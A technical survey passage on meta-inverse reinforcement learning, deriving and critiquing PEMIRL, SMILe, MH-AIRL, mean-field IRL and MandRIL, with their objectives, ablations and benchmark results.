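Here p(m) is the prior probability of a context, and p(m | τ) is its probability given the trajectory. The average is over contexts from the prior and over the trajectories that the learned reward produces in each context. If the reward ignores m, all contexts produce the same trajectories, so p(m | τ) equals p(m) and the mutual information is zero.

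The true p(m | τ) is too hard to compute, so the learner uses q in its place. This gives a lower bound:

I(m; τ) ≥ H(m) + E[ log q(m | τ) ],

where H(m) is the entropy of the prior. Li and colleagues took this bound from *InfoGAN* (2016), a method for generating images. The two sides are equal when q matches the true probabilities.

With two equally likely tasks, such as running forwards and running backwards, H(m) is log 2, or 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The table shows the bound for four inference models.

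| Inference model q | Average of log q | Lower bound on information |
|---|---|---|
| Always certain and always right | 0 | 0.693 |
| 90% confident, right 90% of the time | −0.325 | 0.368 |
| 99% confident, right 90% of the time | −0.470 | 0.224 |
| 50% for each task, because the reward ignores m | −0.693 | 0 |

The second row comes from 0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1 = −0.325, so the bound is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. An overconfident model has a lower bound even though it is right equally often, so maximizing the bound favours a calibrated q. The bound can exceed zero only if the reward produces different behaviour in different contexts.

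### From two matching conditions to one objective

The behaviour has to match the expert's as well as be recognisable, so Yu and colleagues maximise the mutual information subject to two conditions. Both use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical.

- Matching behaviour: in each context, the reward should produce the same distribution of trajectories as the expert. Write A = E[ KL( p_E(τ | m) ‖ p_θ(τ | m) ) ], where p_E is the expert's distribution and p_θ is the one that a reward with parameters θ produces. The condition is A = 0.
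- Matching inference: q should agree with the true probability of each context given a trajectory. Write B = E[ KL( p_θ(m | τ) ‖ q(m | τ) ) ]. The condition is B = 0.

Turning the conditions into penalties with weights α and β gives a single quantity to minimise:

−I(m; τ) + αA + βB.

Both I and B contain the unknown p_θ(m | τ). When β = 1, it cancels:

−I + B = E[ log p(m) − log p_θ(m | τ) ] + E[ log p_θ(m | τ) − log q(m | τ) ] = −H(m) − E[ log q(m | τ) ].

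The prior's entropy H(m) doesn't depend on the networks, so the learner can ignore it. With α = 1 as well, the task is to maximise

−A + L_info, where L_info = E[ log q(m | τ) ].

Minimising A is the same as maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations in each context, which AIRL approximates. PEMIRL is therefore AIRL with a context and one extra term, L_info, the information term from the table.

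Yu and colleagues multiplied L_info by 0.1 in their experiments and described this as a change to β. Strictly, it corresponds to α = 10, because the unknown probability cancels only when β = 1. The experiments therefore put ten times as much weight on matching the expert as the basic derivation does. Some such weighting seems sensible, since L_info alone would favour any behaviour that is easy to recognise, even if no expert behaves that way.

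### Two lemmas for estimating the gradients

The information term is an average over trajectories that the reward would produce, and the learner can't sample these directly. Yu and colleagues prove two lemmas that let the learner use the policy's rollouts instead.

Lemma 1 assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and that the trained policy is optimal for log D − log(1 − D) in every context. The policy then maximises f − log π, as in AIRL, so its rollouts in context m have exactly the maximum-entropy distribution p_θ(τ | m). The result fails when the dynamics are random, because that distribution would make lucky outcomes more likely than any policy can.

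The lemma makes it easy to train q. The learner runs the policy with a known m and adjusts q to give that m a higher probability. Updating the reward is harder, because the reward affects L_info by changing which trajectories occur. Lemma 2 gives the gradient with respect to the reward's parameters θ:

∇L_info = E[ log q(m | τ) · ( Σₜ ∇f(sₜ, aₜ, m) − E_τ′[ Σₜ ∇f(s′ₜ, a′ₜ, m) ] ) ].

Here τ and τ′ are separate rollouts in the same context. The estimate is unbiased if the policy is optimal. The proof also requires deterministic dynamics because it relies on Lemma 1.

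For example, suppose m stands for running forwards, and half of the policy's rollouts are clear forward runs while the other half are aimless shuffling. If q gives "forwards" a probability of 90% after a clear run and 50% after shuffling, the logarithms are −0.105 and −0.693. The gradient is then 0.147 times the difference between the clear run's ∇f and the shuffling's ∇f. A step along this gradient raises the reward for running forwards and lowers the reward for shuffling in this context.

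The formula also shows that the gradient is zero if q gives m the same probability after every rollout, because log q is then constant. A reward that ignores m and a q that always returns 50% can therefore persist even with the information term, since neither provides a signal for training the other. Yu and colleagues initialize q by imitation learning, in which a policy has to reproduce a demonstration's actions using the m inferred from it. The initial q therefore already distinguishes between tasks, which should help avoid this problem.

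### Training and testing step by step

Each round of meta-training has seven steps:

1. Draw two batches of unlabelled demonstrations.
2. Use q to infer a context for each demonstration in one batch. This replaces sampling from the unknown prior p(m).
3. Run the policy with these contexts, keeping m fixed throughout each rollout.
4. Update q to assign a higher probability to the m that produced each rollout.
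5. Update the reward along the gradient in Lemma 2.
6. Update the reward as a discriminator, so that it distinguishes the other batch of demonstrations, with their own inferred contexts, from the rollouts.
7. Improve the policy with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

The policy is optimal only at the end of training, if at all, so the estimates in steps 4 and 5 are biased until then. In addition, q is trained on rollouts but later applied to demonstrations, and its inferences are reliable only once the rollouts resemble the demonstrations.

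Yu and colleagues train the discriminator on rollouts from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current ones, so that it doesn't overfit to the latest. They also give the policy a small bonus for assigning a high probability to the expert's actions in the inferred context. Training on one graphics processor took roughly 2 hours for the maze (about 32 million simulation steps) and 40 hours for the ant (about 13.8 million).

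At meta-testing, the learner infers a context m̂ from one demonstration of a new task. It can then either run the policy π(a | s, m̂) directly, which amounts to copying, or freeze the reward f(s, a, m̂) and train a new policy on it. Training a new policy after the dynamics have changed tests reward transfer. For PEMIRL, this took 5.4 million steps in the maze and 18 million for the ant, compared with 4 million and 15 million on the true reward. The learned reward is therefore nearly as easy to learn from as the true one, but a robot may still need millions of steps of practice after the demonstration.

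### Copying works about as well as in simpler methods

Yu and colleagues tested PEMIRL in four simulated environments. In one, a point moves around a barrier in a maze to reach a goal. In another, an ant runs forwards or backwards. In the other two, a robot arm sweeps an object or pushes a mug to a goal position. The experts learned from the true rewards, which the tested methods did not receive.

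One of the three baselines is AIRL, trained on all the demonstrations without a context. The other two, Meta-IL and Meta-InfoGAIL, infer a context from one demonstration, as PEMIRL does, but do not learn a reward in PEMIRL's sense. Meta-IL trains a policy to copy the demonstrations, and Meta-InfoGAIL adds a discriminator. The table shows average returns under unchanged dynamics (higher is better).

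| Method | Maze | Ant | Sweeper | Mug pusher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −5.21 | 968.80 | −50.86 | −23.36 |
| PEMIRL, copied policy | −7.37 | 846.18 | −74.17 | −27.16 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL | −7.66 | 871.93 | −87.06 | −27.56 |
| Meta-IL | −6.68 | 218.53 | −89.02 | −28.13 |
| AIRL without context | −18.15 | 127.61 | −152.78 | −51.56 |
| Random policy | −51.39 | −55.65 | −259.71 | −106.88 |

PEMIRL's policy closed 88% to 95% of the gap between random and expert performance. It clearly beat the other context-based methods only on the sweeper task, and Meta-InfoGAIL did slightly better on the ant task. AIRL without a context did much worse in every environment, as expected, since it learns a single average reward for conflicting goals. Inferring a context evidently helps a lot in these environments, but learning a reward adds little when the dynamics stay the same.

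### The reward helps when the dynamics change

The reward transfer tests used the maze and the ant. In the maze, according to Yu and colleagues' project page, the learner first saw a demonstration of reaching a new goal with the barrier on the left. The barrier then moved to the right, blocking the demonstrated route. For the ant, the learner saw a healthy ant running forwards or backwards, then had to move in the same direction with two front legs shortened and disabled.

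| Method | Maze with moved barrier | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | −5.37 | 331.17 |
| New policy trained on PEMIRL's reward | −9.04 | 152.62 |
| PEMIRL, copied policy | −28.93 | −46.77 |
| Meta-IL, copied policy | −28.61 | −27.86 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL, copied policy | −29.40 | −51.08 |
| New policy trained on AIRL's reward | −29.07 | −76.21 |
| New policy trained on Meta-InfoGAIL's discriminator | −29.72 | −38.73 |

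All the copied policies got stuck at the barrier or failed to move the ant in the right direction. The policy trained on PEMIRL's reward went around the barrier and performed nearly as well as the expert, but with the ant it reached 46% of the expert's score. In Fu and colleagues' original experiment, where the ant had one known task, a policy trained on AIRL's reward reached 41% of the score of one trained on the true reward. The remaining gap probably comes from AIRL rather than from errors in the inferred context.

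The comparison with copied policies favours PEMIRL, because its new policy had millions of steps of practice under the new dynamics and the copied policies had none. The retrained baselines had that practice, but AIRL had no context, and Meta-InfoGAIL's discriminator converges towards ½ everywhere, which leaves little useful reward signal. A reviewer of Yu and colleagues' paper remarked that none of the baselines was really equipped for this test. A comparison with AIRL trained from scratch on the single new demonstration would be more informative, because it would show how much the other tasks contributed to the reward.

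Another reviewer pointed out that the barrier never moved during meta-training. If it had, a context-based copying method might have learned different routes for different barriers. The experiments show that PEMIRL's reward can handle a kind of change missing from the training data, but they don't show that copying must fail when training includes such changes. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) instead vary the dynamics during training and choose which dynamics the expert should demonstrate in.

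### What the ablations settle

In a reply on the NeurIPS site to reviewers' questions about the information term, Yu and colleagues report repeating the moved-barrier test without it. The return fell from −14.13 to −39.24. This is strong evidence that PEMIRL needs the term, but it doesn't quite confirm that the reward stops depending on m when the term is removed. A reward that didn't depend on m should do about as well as AIRL without a context, which scored −29.07, and −39.24 is much worse.

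One possible reason is that only the information term updates q in the published algorithm. Without that term, q would stay as imitation learning had trained it while the reward and the policy kept changing. The reviewer had suggested training q through the discriminator's and the policy's objectives instead, which might make the term unnecessary. Unless Yu and colleagues changed how q learns for this test, the ablation doesn't rule out that design.

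Another ablation varied the number of entries in m. The true tasks had three, and the returns were −10.58 with one entry, −14.13 with three and −15.41 with five. PEMIRL beat the best copying method in each case, so users don't need to know the right number in advance. Surprisingly, the smallest context did best, even though one number can't smoothly encode every position in a plane. The test goals may vary mainly in one direction, or a rough estimate of the goal may be enough to score well.

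PEMIRL scored −9.04 in the main moved-barrier test but −14.13 in the ablations with the standard three entries, although the reported standard deviations are only about 1. Either the set-up differed or results vary more between experiments than these deviations suggest.

The last ablation added random noise to the point's movement, with a standard deviation of 1 cm in a maze of 60 by 100 cm. PEMIRL scored −17.39 and Meta-IL −30.58. This suggests that the method tolerates some noise, even though both lemmas assume deterministic dynamics. But the noise is small compared with the maze and rarely obscures where the expert was going.

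### The goals were new but the range was not

The maze, sweeper and mug-pushing environments each had 100 training goals and 30 test goals. The test goals were new but came from the same distribution as the training goals, so these tests measure interpolation. If the 100 training goals were spread uniformly at random over the 60-by-100-centimetre maze, a new goal would be about 4 cm from the nearest one on average. The reviewer who questioned the information term also called the generalisation required "fairly minimal".

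The ant experiments did not test new contexts, because the only two tasks, running forwards and running backwards, both appeared in training. The disabled-ant test changed the ant's body, so its result is evidence about new dynamics.

Inferring the goal was also fairly easy. In the maze, sweeping and pushing tasks, a good demonstration ends with the point or the object at the goal, so q could infer the goal well from the last few states. A hidden preference for safety over speed would be harder to infer, because it shows only when the two conflict, and a single demonstration may contain no such conflict.

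Extrapolation would test both the inference model and the reward network. If someone demonstrated the ant running sideways, the inference model would have to return a context different from those for forwards and backwards, and the reward network would have to turn that unfamiliar context into a reward for sideways movement. Training on two tasks prepares neither network for this. In the maze, one could train on goals in the left half and test on goals in the right half. A reward network that had learned to penalise the distance between the point and the encoded goal might succeed, but one that had learned a separate reward pattern for each region would fail. A random split of goals can't distinguish between these two reward networks.

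All the demonstrations, including those at meta-testing, came from the original dynamics. The barrier moved and the ant lost the use of its legs only after q had inferred the context. If an injured ant had given the demonstration, its gait would have been unlike any in q's training data, and q might have inferred the wrong goal because of the injury.

A later comparison is much less favourable to PEMIRL. *Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) tested ten methods on nine navigation and manipulation tasks with only a few demonstrations of each target task. PEMIRL succeeded in 11.0% of trials on average, while AIRL trained on demonstrations of several tasks, without a context, succeeded in 26.1%. The paper attributes PEMIRL's result to meta-training, since all methods had the same budget and PEMIRL had to use part of its budget on other tasks. That disadvantage would matter less to someone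 who needs rewards for many new tasks, because meta-training happens only once. The comparison also departs from PEMIRL's assumption that only the reward varies, because seven of the nine tasks come from a benchmark in which each task has its own dynamics.

PEMIRL's original tasks all differ in a goal that the state doesn't reveal, so a hidden context is bound to help. But real demonstrators may differ for reasons that the state already records. *Does Latent Context Help?* (Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues, 2026) found that giving each vessel a PEMIRL-style context made predictions worse on ship-navigation data. Others have extended the approach to new settings, such as large crowds in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025).

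## Hidden contexts for sets of demonstrations, long tasks and crowds

PEMIRL infers a hidden context from one demonstration by one agent. But one demonstration can be too little to identify a goal, and a single context describes a task with several stages poorly. In a crowd, an agent's reward may also depend on what everyone else is doing. Other researchers have adapted inferred contexts to each of these cases.

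### One code for several demonstrations

*SMILe* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel, 2019) gives the learner a set of demonstrations of the same task. An encoder network turns the set into a single code C, which doesn't depend on the order of the demonstrations. The policy π(a | s, C) and the discriminator D(s, a, C) both receive this code and train against each other, as in adversarial IRL.

Ghasemipour and colleagues train the encoder only on the discriminator's errors because the discriminator receives the expert's data directly, whereas the policy would have to learn from the reward alone what matters in a demonstration.

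SMILe has no mutual-information term, but grouping the demonstrations has much the same effect. Suppose half of the training tasks are to run forwards and half to run backwards, and the policy ignores the code and runs each way half of the time. The experts also run each way half of the time overall, so the discriminator needs the code to distinguish the policy from them. Given the code for a forwards task, in which the expert never runs backwards, the best discriminator outputs 2/3 for a forward step and 0 for a backward one. The encoder therefore learns to put the direction into the code, and the policy learns to follow it.

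Grouping demonstrations also affects what the code contains. If each code were matched only with steps from the same demonstration, it might record incidental details such as the starting position. In SMILe, a code made from some demonstrations is used to help judge steps from other demonstrations of the same task, so the most useful information to encode is what the demonstrations share. Several demonstrations also reduce uncertainty, since four slow runs are better evidence of a low target speed than a single slow run, which may be due to a stumble.

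This approach requires someone to know which demonstrations belong together. That's easy for a researcher who asks an expert to repeat each task, but hospital records aren't sorted by the physician's goal. The learner must also practise in every training task. Liu and Zhang consider this the main practical obstacle for these methods, because it's often easier to obtain recordings of a robot cleaning many rooms than to recreate the rooms. SMILe reduces the practice needed by storing old rollouts and training on them again.

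SMILe outputs a policy, not a reward. Its discriminator is an ordinary classifier like GAIL's, so after successful training it is of little use as a fixed reward. Ghasemipour and colleagues remark that "imitation learning" is the more accurate name for methods that recover only a policy. Their experiments therefore test a mapping from context to behaviour.

### New speeds, goals and bodies

In the first test, a simulated cheetah has to run at a target speed. The 31 training speeds ranged from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.1, and the 30 test speeds lay halfway between them. The learner received one to four demonstrations of each test speed. The main baseline, Meta-BC, uses the same encoder and policy but trains them by behavioural cloning. The table shows the average error in speed, by the number of demonstrations per training task.

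| Method | 4 demonstrations | 16 demonstrations | 64 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-BC | 0.931 | 0.643 | 0.468 |
| SMILe, sees states and actions | 0.181 | 0.125 | 0.102 |
| SMILe, sees states only | 0.186 | 0.113 | 0.121 |

SMILe clearly beats cloning, even without seeing the expert's actions. But every test speed is only 0.05 away from a training speed, so the test is one of very fine-grained interpolation. A policy that ran at exactly the nearest training speed would beat every entry in the table.

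In the second test, an ant walks to a point on a circle of radius 2. The 32 training points were spread around the circle, and the 16 test points again lay midway between neighbours, about 0.2 from the nearest training point. SMILe's ant came close to most of the test points, while Meta-BC's came close to hardly any. This is also interpolation, since the training points go all the way round the circle.

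The third test varied the dynamics instead of the goal. Ghasemipour and colleagues randomised the physical properties of a two-legged walker, trained on 50 versions and tested on 25 others. On their scale, 0 is the score of a policy trained only on the standard walker and 1 is the score of an expert trained on the test version. SMILe scored 0.71 with actions and 0.74 without, and Meta-BC scored −0.40. Meta-DAgger, which can use an expert's action for any state the learner reaches, scored only 0.28. Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest that small errors in copying actions soon make a walker fall over, while SMILe's training directly rewards reaching the same upright states as the expert. One demonstration evidently carries useful information about the walker's body, at least when the test bodies come from the same randomisation as the training bodies.

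The last experiment was meant to require several demonstrations. The ant sees two lists of four numbers, one from each side of a hidden boundary, and must walk to one of two places depending on which list comes first. Each demonstration shows one pair of lists and the correct destination. On 32 new boundaries, SMILe chose correctly 68% of the time, while Meta-BC did no better than chance (50%).

The 68% result is too low to show that SMILe combines information from several demonstrations, though Ghasemipour and colleagues take it as evidence that it does. A simple rule could subtract one demonstrated list from the other and check whether the difference between the new lists points the same way. If the lists are spread evenly, a rough calculation gives this rule about 75% accuracy after a single demonstration, and SMILe received up to eight. One NeurIPS reviewer of *SMILe* (2019) suggested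 comparing it with a linear classifier for this reason.

The same reviewer summed up the method as "AIRL with conditioning" and asked for tests of extrapolation rather than interpolation. The cheetah would have suited such a test, with training at speeds up to 2 and testing at speeds from 2 to 3. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes an extrapolation test for agents that learn from rewards instead of demonstrations. The agents train on goals in three quadrants of a plane and are then tested on goals in the fourth. One version of that paper's method adapts to the fourth quadrant, though over a long period.

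### Later uses of grouped demonstrations

Two more recent methods keep SMILe's grouped demonstrations but return an explicit reward. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, encode a set of trajectories with a network f and feed the code to a reward network g. For each training task, the learner receives trajectories and a separate sample of states with their true rewards R(s). It then minimises

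E[ (g(s, f(τ₁, …, τ_N)) − R(s))² ].

This is ordinary supervised learning, with no discriminator and no practice in a simulator until the learner needs a policy. The labels also remove reward ambiguity in the training tasks. The demonstrations don't have to be good, because the labels show which rewards go with which behaviour, including clumsy attempts and gestures. In simulated robot tasks, Schwarzer and colleagues inferred rewards from arbitrarily bad demonstrations about as accurately as those demonstrations allowed. However, someone has to supply true rewards for the training tasks.

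Schwarzer and colleagues prove that their method makes the best possible inference given enough data, but the proof covers only interpolation because it assumes that trajectories and rewards follow the same distribution in training and in use.

Liu and Zhang's own method, MPG, removes the need to practise in every training task. Its discriminator d receives one demonstration and a single step, and learns whether the step suits the demonstrated task. Steps from other demonstrations of the same task are positive examples. Steps from different tasks are negative examples, as are the learner's own steps. The learner practises only in the target task, with the reward

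d(sₜ, aₜ) + λ[p(sₜ) − p(sₜ₊₁)],

where p estimates how many steps away the nearest expert state is. The second term pays the agent for returning towards the expert's path, which helps because a discriminator gives little guidance far from it. This term has nearly the same form as potential-based shaping.

MPG succeeded in 81.2% of trials, on average 24.7 points more than the best of nine baselines on each task. However, its discriminator also trains on the few demonstrations of the target task, so the task is not an unseen context at test time. The experiments varied object positions, table layouts and starting poses within a known task, so they measure how well the reward interpolates between these variations.

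### Separating the task from the skill

A single code has a lot to describe when a task has several stages. For example, suppose a cheetah must speed up to half its target speed, stop, and then reach the full target speed. The target differs from task to task, but every task requires accelerating and braking. Chen, Tamboli and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe these two levels separately. Their method, MH-AIRL, has a task code C that stays fixed for the whole episode and a skill z that the agent chooses again at every step. The policy is a product of two parts:

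π(z′, a | s, z, C) = π_high(z′ | s, z, C) · π_low(a | s, z′, C).

The high-level policy takes the state, the previous skill z and the task code as input and selects the next skill z′. It tends to keep the previous skill while that skill still suits the state. The low-level policy then selects the action. Demonstrations of all the tasks can help train each skill, so each task needs fewer demonstrations of its own.

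Nobody labels the tasks or the skills in the demonstrations, so MH-AIRL trains two inference networks. One infers C from a whole trajectory, as in PEMIRL, and has the same kind of mutual-information term. The other infers each skill from C, the earlier skills and the trajectory up to the step that the skill produced. It can't use later steps, because the agent didn't know the future when it chose the skill. The matching term is called directed information, and the learner maximises a lower bound on it:

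Σₜ ( E[ log q(zₜ | x₀…xₜ, z₀…zₜ₋₁, C) ] + H(zₜ | x₀…xₜ₋₁, z₀…zₜ₋₁, C) ).

Here q is the second inference network and xₜ contains the state at step t and the action that led to it. The first part is high when the agent's behaviour shows which skill it is using. The second part, the entropy of the skill choice, discourages the agent from using one skill for everything.

Adversarial IRL then runs almost unchanged on an enlarged problem, where the state is (s, z) and the action is (z′, a). In each round, the learner infers a task code and skills for the demonstrations, then updates the discriminator and both policies as if these guesses were correct.

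### What each part of MH-AIRL contributes

Chen and colleagues used four simulated environments. The cheetah had to run at varying target speeds. A two-legged walker had to follow a fixed sequence of speeds, but its mass varied. An ant had to reach varying goals by walking parallel to one axis and then the other. In a kitchen, a robot had to complete four of seven subtasks, such as opening the microwave, in one of 24 orders. The kitchen demonstrations came from people, and the others came from trained expert agents. The table shows the average reward per episode.

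| Method | Cheetah | Walker | Ant | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 376.55 | 399.95 | 1593.17 | 400.00 |
| MH-AIRL | 292.79 | 357.59 | 1530.82 | 352.59 |
| MH-AIRL with GAIL in place of AIRL | 211.32 | 268.92 | 1064.78 | 212.13 |
| MH-AIRL without the task code | 126.85 | 225.48 | 533.80 | 83.97 |
| Option-GAIL (skills, no task code) | −44.89 | 132.01 | 383.05 | 204.73 |
| DI-GAIL (skills, no task code) | 56.77 | 225.22 | 328.06 | 131.79 |

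Removing the task code reduced performance the most. In the kitchen, the score fell from 88% of the expert's to 21%, because a robot that doesn't know which order to follow can only learn an average of all the orders. Replacing AIRL with GAIL also reduced performance in every environment, but in PEMIRL's tests, methods built on AIRL and GAIL were about equally good at copying the expert.

The ablation keeps the skills. To test them, Chen and colleagues compared MH-AIRL with three methods that have none: PEMIRL, SMILe and MAML-IL, which adapts a cloned policy by gradient steps. MH-AIRL did better in all four environments, with the widest margins in the ant and kitchen tasks. But these methods also differ from MH-AIRL in other ways, so running MH-AIRL with a single skill would have been a cleaner test. A narrower ablation hid the task code from the low-level policy only, and the walker did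 worse because the right way to speed up depends on its mass.

The learned skills look meaningful. The cheetah used one skill to accelerate and another to brake. In another test, a point moved to different goals in a square cell, and the method discovered four skills, one for each direction.

The speeds, masses and ant goals in the tests were new draws from the training distributions, so they measure interpolation. The kitchen could have tested recombination, with familiar subtasks in an order that never occurred in training. But its task code is a list of 24 entries with a single 1, so each order has its own entry, which doesn't encode the subtasks in it. A network can't learn what an entry means if that entry was always 0 in training. The high kitchen score therefore suggests that the test orders had appeared in training, although Chen and colleagues describe the test tasks as absent from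 the demonstrations. A code that listed the four subtasks in sequence would make recombination possible.

The learner received the true value of C at test time, so none of these tests required it to infer a context from a new demonstration. It is unclear why supplying the true value worked in the cheetah and ant tasks. If the demonstrations are unlabeled, the learner could reverse the sign of every code and satisfy its objective equally well, but it would then pursue the wrong goal when given the true code. Something other than the stated objective presumably tied the codes to the right goals.

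Chen and colleagues also transferred the point's skills from the cell to two new mazes. Agents that started with these skills learned to reach four difficult goals in each maze much faster than agents trained with two standard methods. The mazes were outside the training distribution, so this is some evidence that the skills extrapolate. However, the agents received the true reward on reaching a goal, so the experiment didn't test a learned reward.

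MH-AIRL is also complicated to train. Chen and colleagues had to tune how often each of its five networks updates, and settled on a ratio of 1:3:10 for the discriminator, the policies and the inference networks. *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2025) cites their work and extends hierarchical imitation from single agents to teams.

### Rewards that depend on the crowd

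A taxi driver's best choice of area depends on where the other taxis are. Modelling every pair of drivers quickly becomes impractical, so researchers use mean-field games, which model a very large crowd of interchangeable agents, each too small to affect the whole. An agent needs to track only the share of the crowd in each state, called the mean field μ. The crowd is in equilibrium when each agent's policy is the best response to μ and everyone following that policy produces μ.

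*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (AAAI proceedings, March 2024) adds a hidden context m to this model, in a method called PEMMFIRL. The virus task in its experiments shows how context and crowd interact. At each step, a healthy agent goes out or stays at home. The reward is −1 for each step of illness and −m for each step at home. An agent that goes out becomes infected with a probability of 0.81 times the infected share of the crowd, and an infected agent recovers with probability 0.3 per step.

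If m = 1, a step at home lowers the reward as much as a step of illness, so staying at home is never worthwhile. Everyone goes out, and in a long game the infected share settles at about 63%. If m = 0.5, agents stay at home often enough to hold the infected share at about 37%. At that level both choices are equally good, but an agent would go out if fewer people were infected and stay at home if more were. (These figures ignore the entropy bonus described below, which adds some randomness.) A learner that ignored how many people were infected could therefore mistake a reaction to the outbreak for a change in preferences.

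For each context, the expert's policy and mean field together maximise

E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ, μₜ, m) − log πₜ(aₜ | sₜ, m) ],

subject to the condition that the crowd moves as the policy dictates:

μₜ₊₁(s′ | m) = Σₛ μₜ(s | m) Σₐ πₜ(a | s, m) P(s′ | s, a, μₜ).

Unlike in maximum-entropy IRL for one agent, the reward and the transition probabilities P now depend on μ, and the condition is new. The learner fits its reward with PEMIRL's objective, which matches the demonstrations in each context and keeps the context recognisable. Computing the mean field for every candidate reward would be too slow, so the learner estimates it from the demonstrations. To find the share of the crowd in state s at time t in context m, it counts the demonstrations that are in s at that time and weights each one by q(m | τ), the inferred probability that it comes from context m. (The weights should also be divided by their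 total, a step the published formula omits.) The learner therefore uses the inference network both to infer contexts and to estimate the mean field, and unlike PEMIRL, it also trains the network on how well the model matches the demonstrations.

The whole crowd shares one context m, and each value of m defines a separate game in which everyone has the same reward. The standard theory of mean-field games therefore still applies, but the model doesn't describe a city where drivers with different preferences compete for the same passengers.

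### Simulated crowds and New York taxis

Besides the virus task, the researchers simulated the spread of malware, where agents pay to reset an infected machine, and a market where firms pay to improve their product. They compared PEMMFIRL with two mean-field IRL methods that have no context. PEMMFIRL's policies stayed close to the experts' in all three tasks, but the other methods' policies did not, as one would expect without a context.

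Each task had only two contexts, such as m = 0.5 and m = 1 in the virus task, and both appeared in training and in testing. Only the demonstrations were new in testing, so the experiments show that the learner can recognise a known context in a crowd, but they don't test interpolation, recombination or extrapolation. Including an intermediate value such as m = 0.75 would have tested interpolation with little extra work.

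The real-data experiment used a month of taxi trips in part of Queens, New York, divided into a 10-by-10 grid. An earlier study had fitted a mean-field model of drivers' profits to the same data. The researchers added a context with two values, meant to capture preferences such as trip length, and compared PEMMFIRL's policy with the best policy under the earlier model. PEMMFIRL's policy raised drivers' average profit by 2.3% to 3.4%, or 11 to 16 cents a ride, depending on an assumed price limit. Drivers served 0.4% to 0.7% fewer passengers, and most of the lost trips were short.

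These gains are weak evidence that the method recovered real preferences. Both policies were scored by the profit function with the added context, which favours the policy designed for it. The records also don't identify individual taxis, so they couldn't be used to trace a real driver through a shift, and any driver's trajectory of 120 five-minute steps had to be simulated. The taxi experiment didn't compare the method with the two mean-field methods from the simulated tasks or test it in a new context.

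Later mean-field work has gone in other directions. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (2025) cites PEMMFIRL and uses kernels, a standard tool for fitting flexible functions. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) replaces discounted reward with a long-run average. *Inverse reinforcement learning for indefinite mean-field social optimization with multiplicative noise* (2026) covers crowds that cooperate towards a shared objective, which earlier mean-field IRL methods did not.

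## Adapting a reward from a few demonstrations without a context variable

PEMIRL and SMILe infer a context variable for each new task and leave the weights of their trained networks unchanged. Another approach uses no context variable and instead adjusts the weights of the reward function using a few demonstrations of the new task. Demonstrations of related tasks make the right adjustment easier to find.

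### A starting point for gradient descent

Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018) introduced Meta Reward and Intention Learning (MandRIL) in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) finds network weights that a few gradient steps can adapt to a new task. MandRIL uses MAML to find starting weights for a reward network and adapts them by maximum-entropy IRL.

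Let r_θ be a reward network with weights θ, and let the loss L be the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations. Its gradient is

∇L(θ) = (∂r_θ/∂θ) (E[μ] − μ_D).

Here μ_D is how often the demonstrations visit each state and take each action there, and E[μ] is the same frequency under the maximum-entropy model for r_θ. This is Ziebart and colleagues' gradient, except that the sign is reversed because the learner now minimises a loss, and the network's derivatives replace the fixed features.

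Meta-training splits each training task's demonstrations into two sets. The inner update adapts the weights to the task using the first set:

φ = θ − α ∇L_adapt(θ).

The outer update changes the starting weights so that the adapted weights φ give the second set a higher probability:

θ ← θ − β Σ ∇_θ L_check(φ),

where the sum runs over a batch of tasks. Since φ depends on θ, the chain rule gives

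∇_θ L_check(φ) = (I − αH) ∇L_check(φ),

where H contains the second derivatives of L_adapt at θ. Computing H requires knowing how the predicted visits change with the reward. Xu and colleagues' formula includes only the effect of each state's reward on visits to that same state, although a higher reward in one place also draws visits away from others.

A made-up example shows what the outer update achieves. At a junction, the left exit has reward uv and the right exit has reward −uv, where u and v are the two weights. The driver always turns left in half of the training tasks and always turns right in the other half. With v = 0, both exits are equally likely for any u. From there, one inner step with α = 0.5 on a demonstration of turning left leaves u unchanged and moves v to u/2, so the probability of turning left becomes 1/(1 + exp(−u²)). That is 73% if u = 1 and 98% if u = 2. Ordinary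 training on all the tasks together gives both values of u the same loss, because both predict 50% before adaptation. The outer update favors u = 2 because its loss is computed after adaptation.

For a new task, the learner runs only the inner update. Xu and colleagues found that performance kept improving for up to 20 steps, even when they had meta-trained with only one. Each step requires solving the MDP again, so MandRIL needs known dynamics and a manageable number of states. More recently, *One Adapts to Any* (2026) applies MAML's two loops to a language model's reward model to adapt it to a new user from a few examples.

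### In what sense the starting point is a prior

A few gradient steps can't move the weights very far, so the adapted reward stays close to the starting one unless the demonstrations produce large gradients. The starting point therefore acts like a prior belief about the demonstrator's goal. Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018) showed in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* that, for linear regression with squared error, k gradient steps from θ give exactly the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior centred on θ.

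With a single weight, the loss is a parabola with curvature h and its minimum at φ*. After k steps the weight is

φ_k = (1 − w) φ* + w θ, where w = (1 − αh)^k.

A Gaussian prior gives the same kind of weighted average of the best fit φ* and the starting point θ. If αh = 0.1, the starting point makes up 59% of the average after 5 steps and 12% after 20, so taking more steps has the same effect as weakening the prior. If the demonstrations contain no information about a weight, h = 0 and the weight keeps its starting value.

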